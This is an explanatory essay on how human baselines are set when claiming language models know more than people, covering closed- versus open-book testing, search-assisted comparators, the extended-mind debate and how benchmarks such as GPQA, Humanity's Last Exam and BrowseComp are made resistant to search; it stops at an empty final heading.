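# Humans with search access as the baseline for judging language model knowledge

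## What it means to say that a model knows more than a person

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text and produces new text. It can often correctly answer questions about tax law, polymer chemistry or the Hanseatic League, even when it cannot look anything up. Very few people could answer questions on all three subjects, so commentators often say that language models already know more than any person.

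To say that a model knows more than a person is to compare the model's score with human performance, which researchers call the baseline. The baseline might come from a person answering from memory, or from a person with a search engine, reference works and enough time to use them. A model could easily beat a woman who answers from memory and lose to her an hour later, once she has looked the answer up.

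### The usual form of the claim

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, maintains a list called *State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans*. The June 2025 version places "Amount of knowledge" under "Better than all humans", next to chess and reading speed. The entry reads in part: "There is no human whose knowledge breadth comes close." It cites no test and does not specify whether the human may consult a library. "Domain expertise" and "Specialized knowledge" are one group lower, among the things AI does better than *most* humans. PauseAI's strongest claim about knowledge is therefore about breadth, the range of subjects on which someone can answer correctly, and it is more cautious about depth in any one subject.

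Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given two estimates of how much more GPT-4 knows than a person. In May 2023, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reported his view that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. In a later interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett (transcribed by The Singju Post), Hinton said that GPT-4 "knows thousands of times more than you do", though he granted that Bartlett was probably better at interviewing chief executives.

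These multiples have no defined unit, and nobody has counted the facts that GPT-4 or Steven Bartlett knows. Hinton also argues that GPT-4 must compress what it learns by finding analogies, because it holds much more knowledge than a person with roughly a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a brain. That argument is about how the knowledge fits, and it assumes the size of the model's lead.

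Hinton also made a more modest claim about the depth of a model's knowledge. In another interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he told Jon Stewart in October 2025 that a friend who knows a lot about a subject is probably a bit better at it than the model, though the friend will still be impressed.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, writes that AI systems are "vastly more knowledgeable than even the most erudite human mathematicians", because no single person can follow the frontier of every field of mathematics. The remark comes from a write-up of a contest in which the human teams had internet access, but it plainly concerns what mathematicians know from memory. Most people who say that a model knows more than a person seem to be comparing it with the person's memory, though they seldom say so.

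### Testing with the book closed or open

Nobody can directly measure how much a person or a model knows, so testers ask questions and count correct answers. Blind guesses succeed fairly often on multiple-choice questions but almost never on short-answer ones, so anyone interpreting a multiple-choice score needs to account for guessing.

The best-known broad test of this kind is MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It covers 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% (*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, 2023). The MMLU team also tested non-specialists recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who scored 34.5%.

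A score of 34.5% on four-option questions is only about ten points above chance and reflects little knowledge. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so 34.5% corresponds to knowing about 13% of the answers. This estimate is rough, because people can rule out silly options and can also be confidently wrong.

Counting only correct answers also scores a confident error the same as "I don't know." PauseAI lists admitting ignorance among the things that models do worse than most humans. A model could therefore answer more questions correctly than any person and still be less trustworthy on the questions it misses.

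Where the answer comes from also matters. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) distinguishes two cases by analogy with student exams. In an open-book test, the model may search an outside collection such as Wikipedia or the web. In a closed-book test, it gets only the question and must rely on its parameters (also called weights), the numbers adjusted during training. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) used this kind of "closed-book question answering" to measure the knowledge stored in a model's weights.

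Before GPT-4 could search the web, Hinton asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It replied that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton takes this as a sign that the model understood the analogy. He may be right, or the training data may already have contained the comparison, but either way the model answered from knowledge stored in its weights.

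The gap between closed-book and open-book scores can be large. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports both for nanochat, a family of small language models. Larger nanochat models had higher closed-book scores, which fits the idea that they memorize more of their training data. Every model did much better when given a passage containing the answer, but the relative gain was smaller for larger models.

The kind of passage also mattered on one of the question sets, where the models scored higher with the passage that originally accompanied each question than with one from the general training data. The researchers compare the general passage to a textbook and the original one to an answer booklet. "Open-book" conditions therefore vary a good deal, for people as much as for models. A searcher who finds a page that states the answer has an easier job than one who has to piece it together from a review article.

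Closed-book scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the same question during training. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* cites earlier work that attributed high closed-book performance mainly to memorized training questions. This could affect MMLU, because students collected its questions from free online sources. A person with a search engine may likewise find the question online with its answer. Some test writers now try to write search-resistant questions, which a capable person cannot answer by searching within a set time.

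### Who the human is

The words "closed-book" and "open-book" apply to people as well. Combined with differences in training and in numbers, they give five human comparators.

- An unaided individual answers from memory, with no references, tools or helpers. This is the human in Hinton's comparisons and, as far as one can tell, in PauseAI's.
- A search-assisted novice has no training in the field of the question but may use search engines and reference works. AI models are off limits, since otherwise the comparison would partly set the model against itself.
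- A search-assisted expert works under the same rules and has training in the field. Such a person knows which terms to search for and can tell a good source from a bad one.
- A team consists of several people who work together and hand in one answer. Its members can cover different fields, and they can also talk each other out of mistakes.
- A pooled score is the share of questions that at least one person or team in a group answered correctly. No actual person or team need have achieved it.

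The pooled score, which counts a question as correct if anyone in the group answered it correctly, can be much higher than any individual's score. If five people each answer 20 of 100 questions correctly, the pooled score is 20% if they all get the same 20 right and 100% if their correct answers never overlap. In the second case, each person still failed 80 questions, and it may be that nobody in the group knew which of the five answers to trust. Epoch AI computed a pooled score for its mathematics contest but considers it somewhat too optimistic, because the humans had several attempts at a question and the model had one.

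Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with one isolated individual leaves out something essential. That seems right, and it is a reason to report team results alongside individual ones, but it doesn't settle how large the team should be or what it may use.

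Without a limit on tools, the human baseline has no ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, points out that people who may use any technology could first build a superintelligence and then let it do the task. The report therefore limits the humans to the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010. Search engines and online encyclopedias were in everyday use by then, so these hypothetical humans may look things up, but they may not ask a chatbot.

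The time allowed is one of two settings that change what any of the comparators can do. Extra time does little for an unaided person on a purely factual question, such as the date of a treaty, because they either remember the answer or they don't. A person with search access can use the time to open more pages, so a novice given five minutes to search is in effect a different baseline from the same novice given a full day.

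The comparison also depends on the person's field of expertise. Whether someone is an expert depends on the question, so a chemist with a doctorate is a novice on contract law. A test described as comparing a model with "PhDs" may be comparing it with experts or with highly educated novices, depending on who received which questions.

Published human baselines often omit details such as time limits. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. The benchmarks mostly test visual perception rather than knowledge, so the finding is only suggestive for tests of knowledge.

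*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* made this complaint in 2023. It judged claims of superhuman language understanding at the time to be poorly grounded, and recommended training, motivating and paying human participants properly and making their results reproducible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, says developers should report the number and qualifications of the human participants and the resources they could use. With that information, readers can at least tell whether the comparison is matched, meaning that people and model answered the same questions under comparable rules.

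### Why breadth is the easy case

A language model almost certainly knows about more subjects than any one person working unaided. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) describes a model as having trained on more text than any human could read in a thousand lifetimes. Reading is not the same as knowing, but a calculation from the MMLU figures shows how hard it is for one person to match a model's breadth.

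The MMLU team estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score on each exam that the questions came from, and made an educated guess where they had no such score. The estimate therefore combines the scores of different people, such as a top law candidate on the law questions and a top medical candidate on the medical ones, rather than measuring one person across all 57 subjects.

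If a specialist scored 89.8% in three subjects and 34.5%, the same as the Mechanical Turk participants, in the other 54, their average across the 57 subjects would be about 37%. Someone who had mastered ten subjects would average about 44%. These averages are somewhat low, because an educated specialist would probably do better than 34.5% outside their own subjects. Even so, a model with middling scores in every subject would have a higher average, and it could do this without being the best in any subject.

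### Better than whom?

By the same figures, a model that scored 60% would far exceed the typical person but fall well short of the expert estimate. Whether to call it superhuman depends on the definition, and published definitions vary widely.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) dates to 2023, ranks systems by percentile. In the version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans.

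Other authors use different human reference points. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for general intelligence, which it does not present as a superhuman level. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a scheme by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks whose "superhuman" tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which a few humans have made. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A system could be superhuman in one of these senses and far from it in another.

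Even "better than every human" can mean either that no person knows as much as the model overall or that no person knows more than the model about any subject. Suppose 57 specialists, one for each MMLU subject, each score 89.8% in their own subject and 34.5% in the others, while a model scores 80% in every subject. Each specialist's total is about 35%, so the model beats all 57 of them overall. But in each subject, one specialist beats the model, and the 57 would also beat it as a team, scoring 89.8%, if each answered the questions in their own subject. The model's breadth therefore supports only the claim about overall knowledge.

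These calculations all assume that people answer from memory. With a search engine, a specialist can score above 34.5% outside their own subject. How far the score rises depends on the time allowed, the searcher's training and how easily the answers can be found by searching. The remaining question is which of these people a language model outperforms when they can look things up.

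## The arguments for and against letting the person look things up

A made-up example shows how much a search engine can change the result of a comparison and what the change depends on.

### What a searcher's score depends on

A person with search access can get a question right in two ways. They may recall the answer. Or they may fail to recall it, find a page that contains it before time runs out, and understand the page well enough to pick the answer out. If *k* is the chance of recall, *f* the chance of finding the right page in time and *u* the chance of understanding it, then

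chance of a correct answer = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *f* × *u*

Suppose a woman can recall 5% of the answers on each of two tests and looks up the rest. The first test covers plain facts, such as the dates of treaties. She finds the right page nine times in ten and understands it nine times in ten, so her expected score is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.82. The second test covers specialist questions outside her field. She finds the right page one time in five and understands it three times in ten, so her expected score is about 0.11. A closed-book model scores 0.60 on both tests.

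| Test | Person from memory | Same person with search | Closed-book model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Specialist questions | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The model beats the person on both tests when she works from memory. When she can search, she wins on the plain facts but still loses badly on the specialist questions. On a test that mixed both kinds of question, she would overtake the model when plain facts made up about 69% of the questions, so the choice of mix determines which of them scores higher.

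The low value of *u* on specialist questions seems reasonable, even though the woman has the right page in front of her. According to *Do your own research!*, a philosophical article on whether laypeople should investigate things for themselves, anyone without much expertise who goes beyond shallow research runs a considerable risk of going wrong. The article ties understanding to the ability to answer "why" questions, which takes a grasp of causes and connections. A layperson can copy a date from a page without that grasp, but would find it harder to work out from a review article what would happen if one step of a reaction failed.

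The formula is crude because it leaves out searchers who knew the right answer but changed it after reading a bad page. It also treats *k*, *f* and *u* as independent, although training in a field raises all three. An expert with *k* = 0.5, *f* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.8 on the specialist questions would score 0.74 and beat the model.

### The case for a person working from memory

People who prefer the unaided baseline usually appeal to fairness, arguing that if the model can't look things up, the person shouldn't either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving human participants the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. It illustrates this with a test of memory for historical events, which would measure only a system's ability to search if the system could look the events up on the internet. Similarly, the woman in the example scored 82% with a search engine,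 but that doesn't show that she knows 82% of the answers.

OpenAI seems to have used a person without tools as the baseline for one of its internal levels of AI progress. Fortune (2024) reported that the second level, "Reasoners", refers to systems that do basic problem-solving as well as someone with a doctorate and no access to tools.

*A Definition of AGI* objects to letting the model search. It calls reliance on search tools a "capability contortion", a strength in one area that covers for a weakness in another. It argues that search hides a model's inability to reliably recall what its weights store, which leads it to make things up. Search also hides the model's lack of lasting memory of its own experience, which looking up facts in a database can't replace. The paper's general-knowledge questions cover what most well-educated adults have come across, so it presumably assumes a person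 answering from memory.

One objection to banning reference materials is that the ban can handicap a person much more than a model. The model has done an enormous amount of reading before the test, and the ban takes none of that away. A person who has spent twenty years learning where to look things up loses most of what makes them good at their job.

The usual reply is that exams have always worked like this. A candidate who has read more is better prepared, and examiners conclude that the candidate knows more, however the knowledge was acquired. That seems right about the word "knows", but it doesn't justify an unaided human baseline once the model can search as well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. Its rule about equal tools would then give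 the person a search engine. The paper admits that testing this way awkwardly makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. So fairness is an argument for giving the person and the model the same access, and it supports an unaided human baseline only when the model is closed-book.

Another argument is that people who already know a fact can notice that it bears on the problem in front of them. Someone who has never heard of the fact has no reason to look it up, and *f* in the formula is zero for a search that nobody starts. Anyone with a browser can read about compost heaps and atom bombs, but only a person who already has some idea of a chain reaction is likely to connect the two unprompted.

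Psychologists test something close to the ability to notice that two distant facts belong together. *A Definition of AGI* includes "retrieval fluency", the speed and ease with which someone produces ideas, associations and solutions from stored knowledge. One sample task is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible. Retrieval fluency is worth 6 of the definition's 100 points, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 4. These tasks reward producing many ideas quickly, but they don't directly test whether someone notices connections between distant facts.

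Defenders of search can answer that searching, like browsing a library shelf, also turns up things nobody was looking for. This is true, but it helps only a person who starts near the right topic. A more damaging objection is that a test question already shows the person what to look up. One of the sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* asks for the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration, and a person who has never heard of an electron acceptor can simply search for the phrase. The argument from connections is therefore a weak reason to ban search from a quiz, even though it is a good reason to value stored knowledge. It would count for more on an open-ended task, such as proposing a research idea, where nobody tells the participant which facts are relevant.

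Recall is also fast. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends recording response speed for every ability, because a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. A person who needed ten minutes to look up each of a thousand facts would spend 167 hours searching, or about four working weeks. For someone who has to combine many facts, or answer while a patient is waiting, having to search is close to not having the knowledge at all.

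Using an outside tool is sometimes faster than working in the head. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) cites David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's measurements of people playing Tetris. Players took about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine a falling shape turned through 90 degrees, but only about 300 to turn it on the screen with a button, including the time to choose the button. If speed matters, a tester can let the person search, time both the person and the model, and report the times next to the scores.

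### The case for a person with references

The simplest argument for search access is that people have it. Lawyers, engineers and doctors look things up all day, so a test that forbids it measures them under conditions they rarely work in. Psychologists and AI researchers call the match between a test and real conditions "ecological validity".

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, makes ecological validity one of its six principles. It leaves open whether people should have tools, including AI tools, when they set a human baseline, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task. It gives the example of a self-driving car. We would learn little about whether the car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, because the car would be replacing drivers who have them.

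One argument against letting the person look things up is that schools and licensing boards have good reasons for banning books in exams. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that psychologists also restrict tools when they want to isolate one ability, and Morris and colleagues list assessment among the situations in which people may do better to work without AI. But exams are meant to show what one candidate has learned, whereas someone deciding whether to ask a model or a colleague wants to know which will give the better answer, and the colleague will be able to search the web.

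Another argument for allowing search rests on what "beyond human" is supposed to mean in practice. If a competent person could find an answer with ten minutes of searching, a model that recalls it saves ten minutes but doesn't give anyone an answer that was previously out of reach. When Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at its one task, they compare it with the world's top scientists. The comparison would mean very little if those scientists had to work without computers.

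A similar point applies to their definition of the lower levels, where the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A comparison of English writing, for example, counts only fluent, literate adults. If the task is to answer factual questions, the relevant skill for most working adults surely includes looking things up.

The obvious objection is that the ten minutes a search takes matter. Most people never make the search, and they use a two-second answer in places where they wouldn't use a ten-minute one. Across a billion users, that could be a bigger change than a few answers that no human could have found. This seems correct, but it is a claim about time and convenience. A commentator who means it should say that models make knowledge much faster and easier to get, without also saying that models know more than people can find out.

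A third reason to allow search comes from risk assessment. Someone worried that a model could help a user make a weapon wants to know what the model adds to what the user could already find online. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide calls this kind of research a human uplift study. Such a study measures whether an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task relative to a "status quo", for which the guide's example is an internet search.

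The risk argument settles which tools the control group in an uplift study should have, but it doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than the people in that group. An uplift study compares a person who has a model with a person who has only the internet, so it doesn't directly compare the model with a person. A model could score below a good searcher on every question and still help that searcher by suggesting what to look for. It could also score far above a searcher and help little, if what the searcher lacks is laboratory skill. The same guide tells evaluators to decide why they are running a test before they decide anything else, and measuring uplift calls for a different experiment from comparing a model with a person.

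### Where the help should stop

If a person may use a search engine, it is hard to say why they may not call a friend who knows the subject. If one friend is acceptable, so is a team, which could take six months and commission new experiments. In the end, the "human" is all of civilization, including AI models. Allowing no outside help seems to set a natural boundary.

Excluding AI is particularly hard when the person is allowed to search. Morris and colleagues classify even looking for information with a search engine as using "AI as a Tool". Many search engines now also put an AI-written summary above their results, so a tester who wants search without AI has to block the summaries or restrict the person to the technology available at some date, as Genewein and colleagues do with their 2010 limit.

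One reply is that the boundary around an unaided person is less natural than it looks. A ban on tools may or may not cover pencil and paper, which many people need to multiply two six-digit numbers. Clark and Chalmers also mention counting on one's fingers and rearranging Scrabble tiles to prompt a word. Models raise the same problem, because many of them write out pages of working before they answer, which resembles using scratch paper. A tester who chooses the unaided baseline must therefore also decide which aids to allow, though with fewer such decisions to make than a tester who allows search.

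*A Definition of AGI* limits its standard, by stipulation, to abilities that well-educated individuals often have. It explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all such individuals, which it describes as a superhuman aggregate. This rules out a team or a civilization as the baseline, but leaves open whether the individual may search the web.

The most practical reply is to set a budget of time and money. The tester states who the person is, how long they have and how much they may spend. A budget of thirty minutes and no money rules out the six-month project and the new experiments without the tester having to define what counts as a tool.

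The formula can also be used to estimate how more search time would change the score. Suppose the woman from the example has a one-in-five chance of finding the right specialist page in each half hour, independently of the half hours before. After two hours, *f* has risen from 0.2 to 0.59 and her score from 0.11 to about 0.22. After eight hours, *f* is 0.97 and her score is about 0.33. Her score can't go much higher, because she still understands only three pages in ten, so she would lose to the model however long she searched.

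She can get past that limit only if *u* rises, which means learning the subject. She might well do that in two years, but she would then no longer be a novice. For a specialist question, then, allowing more search time matters mainly because enough of it changes the comparator from a novice to someone who has learned the subject.

Opponents of time limits can rightly object that thirty minutes is arbitrary. This matters less if the tester reports scores at several limits, so that readers can see how much time a person needs to match the model. "The model beats a novice who has half an hour" is also more useful than "the model is superhuman", because a reader with a whole day can tell that the claim may not apply to them.

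Spending the same amount of money on the person as on the model is a bad way to set the person's budget. If an answer from the model costs ten cents and the person is paid 30 dollars an hour, the person gets twelve seconds. That is enough time to recall an answer but hardly enough to search for one, so the comparison is in effect with a person who can't look things up. A budget based on the time people would really spend on such a question, perhaps five minutes for a trivia fact and a week for a medical diagnosis, at least corresponds to a decision that somebody faces.

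### Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

The arguments so far assume that the search engine is a tool and that a person's mind ends roughly at the skull. Clark and Chalmers reject the second assumption. In their best-known example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

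Clark and Chalmers argue that if something outside the head works in a way that we would happily call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the thinking. In their example, Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was there before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides what he does just as Inga's memory guides her.

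They don't extend the idea to everything within reach. Otto's notebook has four features that make it count:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary. In 1998 they wrote that the internet "is likely to fail on multiple counts", except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Smartphones have since made the web easy to consult almost anywhere, so many people now come much closer to meeting the first two conditions.

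Web search has trouble meeting the other two conditions, that the person accepted the information earlier and that they accept it automatically when they retrieve it. A page that someone finds for the first time during a test contains nothing they accepted earlier. A good searcher doesn't automatically accept what comes up, since checking sources against each other is a large part of the skill. So the better someone is at searching, the less the web resembles Otto's notebook. A person's own notes easily meet the conditions. If Clark and Chalmers are right, taking away a researcher's files before a test is therefore a little like making her forget things, while taking away her search engine is not.

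Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the idea rests on a mistake. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled to the mathematician". They object that a close connection between two things doesn't make one a part of the other. Nerve cells, for example, connect closely with the muscles they control but are not parts of those muscles.

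In their view, whether something is thinking depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from a social convention, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because English speakers use those marks that way. They also argue that brains process information quite differently from notebooks and DVD players. They concede that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process mental, which leaves their own proposal open to dispute too.

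Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher reply in *Cognitive Spread* that this criticism is based on a misunderstanding. The claim is that Otto's brain and notebook together make up a larger system, in which the notebook does the job that memory does in an ordinary mind. Nobody claims that the notebook becomes part of his brain. They agree that the pencil isn't thinking when a mathematician writes down a sum she has already done in her head, but argue that when she multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, the position of the figures is part of how she gets the answer.

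They do accept that a close connection isn't enough. A bungee jumper and his cord are closely connected, but no thinking takes place in the cord. Their own condition is that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its symbols mean, which involves a kind of self-criticism. A careful searcher who notices that two pages disagree and works out which is wrong might do better by that standard than by the requirement of automatic trust.

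Testers can use this baseline without settling the dispute. Adams and Aizawa have no reason to deny that Otto reaches the museum, and a count of correct answers measures what he can do with his notebook, whether his beliefs are all in his head or partly in the notebook. The dispute does affect how testers should describe the result. If Adams and Aizawa are right, a search-assisted person who outscores a model has shown that she can find out more than the model can recall, and it would be misleading to say that she knows more.

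### Mistaking access for knowledge

People are bad at distinguishing what they know from what they can look up. Fisher, Goddu and Keil tested this in nine experiments published in 2015. Participants considered questions such as how a zipper works or why the moon has phases. Half looked the answers up online, and the other half received the answers they would have found. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help.

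The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although both groups had received the same information. The effect appeared in follow-up experiments even when the search turned up nothing useful. Searching alone seems to have made people feel more knowledgeable about topics they had not looked up.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the same inflated confidence in four more experiments. People who searched rated themselves higher than people who had only read the same explanations did. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on how doctors judge their own knowledge, lists several studies with similar results and one that failed to reproduce them.

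Internet search may be one case of a more general effect, in which people mistake knowledge available elsewhere for their own. *Too humble for words* cites research in which people rated their ability to explain natural phenomena more highly after hearing that experts understood those phenomena, though they had learned nothing about the phenomena themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI systems supply answers more smoothly, so a person with a chatbot may misjudge their own knowledge in the same way.

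These findings are weak support for Clark and Chalmers, even though they show people treating the web as an extension of their own memory, because the participants were rating what they could do *without* outside help. If searching raised their ratings without raising their ability, they were wrong about themselves, as Otto would be if he expected to find the museum with his notebook at home. The experiments therefore show where people feel the boundary between their memory and the web lies, which is poor evidence of where it actually lies.

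Whether the illusion does any harm depends on the baseline. According to the review of doctors' self-assessment, it is relatively benign if a doctor judges her knowledge with access to the same references she will use at work, because her judgment then predicts her performance accurately. The same judgment would be too optimistic if she had to work without them. The review also suggests that knowing how and where to find information may matter more than memorizing it.

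The illusion could also lower a searcher's score, if people who feel sure of an answer don't look it up. Suppose the woman in the example skips the search on three in ten of the plain facts she can't recall, because she wrongly thinks she knows them. Her score falls from 0.82 to 0.59, just below the model's 0.60. The three in ten is a guess, because the experiments measured confidence and not decisions about when to search. But the possibility is one reason to measure how well people do with references, instead of asking them how well they would do or assuming they will search whenever it would help.

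## How questions are written so that searching does not answer them

The woman in the example did well with a search engine on treaty dates and badly on specialist questions outside her field. A test writer can deliberately make searchers do badly in two ways. The writer can make the right page hard to find, which lowers *f*, the chance of finding it in time. The writer can also ask for something an untrained reader can't work out even with the page open, which lowers *u*, the chance of understanding it.

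Question writers are poor judges of whether searching will answer their questions, because they already know the answers and where to find them. Most of the methods therefore test each question on a person or a program and discard it if the tester solves it.

### Questions that defeat a simple program

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), from 2018, is a collection of multiple-choice science questions from standardized tests. Its makers ran two simple programs on every question. One searched a large body of text for sentences that resembled the question, and the other measured how often words in the question occur together with words in each option. Questions that both programs got wrong went into a Challenge Set, and the rest went into an Easy Set. The Challenge Set holds 2,590 of the 7,787 questions, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021).

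The two programs used to sort the questions scored close to zero on the Challenge Set, as expected, and 74% and 78% on the Easy Set. The results for other question-answering programs are more informative because those programs had no part in the sorting. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), the paper that introduced ARC, reports that they generally scored between 55% and 65% on the Easy Set, but none did significantly better than chance on the Challenge Set.

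A person with the same text might have done much better than the search programs. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018) reports that ARC's creators examined 100 Challenge questions by hand and judged that the text supplied with the test could answer 95% of them. The search programs favored single sentences that resembled the question and missed sets of sentences that answer it only in combination. The Challenge Set was therefore hard for the search programs of 2018, which is a much weaker property than being hard for a person who can combine two sentences.

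Winograd schemas, which are older than ARC, resist searching for a different reason. Each is a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, such as "The atlas wouldn't fit on the shelf because it was too tall." Here "it" is the atlas, but if "low" replaces "tall", "it" is the shelf. No page states the answer, and people need only common sense to work it out. A Winograd schema can therefore resist searching completely and still be almost useless for testing whether a model knows more than a person.

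### Questions that defeat a person with a browser

A more demanding method is to let capable people search for the answer to each question and keep only the questions they fail. The best-known test of this kind is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions described as "Google-proof" in its title. Skilled people from other fields had trouble answering them.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a test for models that search the web, describes a procedure in which three people try each question using only web search. The question is removed if any of them solves it within 30 minutes. A question that each tester has a 50% chance of solving would stay in the test 12.5% of the time, and one that each has a 10% chance of solving would stay in 73% of the time. The procedure is good at removing easy questions, but it leaves in many that some searchers would solve.

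Testing questions this way also takes a lot of time. Each question that survives takes up to an hour and a half of unsuccessful searching, or up to about 500 hours for the 335 questions in the final test. Testers who are bored or badly paid will give up early, which will make the questions they test look harder to answer by searching than they are.

### Questions about what people seldom write down

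A question can also be hard to answer by searching because few people have published the answer. Laboratory work relies on a lot of such knowledge. A written protocol lists the steps, but an experienced technician knows what has probably gone wrong when they don't work.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe the Virology Capabilities Test, whose writers intended the answers to be impossible to find online. Its questions are about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures, often with an image to interpret. Ho and Berg contrast it with ProtocolQA, whose writers inserted errors into published protocols for the test-taker to find. Finding them may be hard from memory, but a person with a browser can compare the altered protocol with the published one.

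Written questions can test only part of this knowledge. Some of it is physical skill, which Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice tests generally miss. Language models also learn mostly from text, so when a model answers a question about unwritten knowledge, either somebody did write the answer down, perhaps in a thesis or an old forum post, or the model worked it out from related facts. Stored knowledge probably has its biggest advantage over a search engine in the first case, because a searcher may not know a phrase that leads to the one page that helps.

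### Expert review and Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam combines several of these methods with review by specialists. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

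Under the rules, questions should be "non-searchable", and each had to be original work or a non-trivial synthesis of published information. Contributors could also use unpublished research, and some based questions on their own experiments. Prizes were $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Each question was first tested on a group of language models. A text-only question with a short answer passed only if six models, including GPT-4o and o1, all got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then suggested improvements and graded the questions, and the organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

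After releasing the exam, the organizers checked it for questions that were easy to look up. They flagged any question that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one. They inspected the flagged questions by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Models scored about the same before and after this audit, so either few of the questions were easy to look up or the audit missed many that were. The audit used fairly weak models, such as GPT-4o mini, and a persistent person might have found answers that those models didn't.

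Reviewers had to judge whether a question followed the guidelines, but the organizers didn't expect them to check every step of its solution. This was probably unavoidable for questions that only a few specialists could answer, and it let in many errors. From their own audits, the organizers estimated a 15.4% rate of expert disagreement with the public questions.

### Starting from the answer

The methods so far start with a question and test whether searching answers it, but a writer can also start with the answer and build a question from it. *LiveBrowseComp* describes BrowseComp as a set of 1,266 questions that its makers built this way and that require sustained browsing.

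The question writer picks a fact from an obscure page and describes it through clues that each fit many other things. One question in K-BrowseComp, a Korean test in the same style, asks for the fourth track on a 2025 album. The song's title has five characters, not counting spaces, and its lyrics contain the Korean for "it's okay" seven times. Checking a song against these clues takes a couple of minutes, but a searcher who has only the clues may have to go through a great many albums. At two minutes each, a thousand albums would take 33 hours.

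These questions are useful to testers because almost nobody can find the answer quickly, but a tester can confirm it in seconds. The difficulty may have little to do with the subject, though. The song question needs no training in music, and an expert on Korean pop would have an advantage mainly from having heard more songs.

### K-BrowseComp and its human trial

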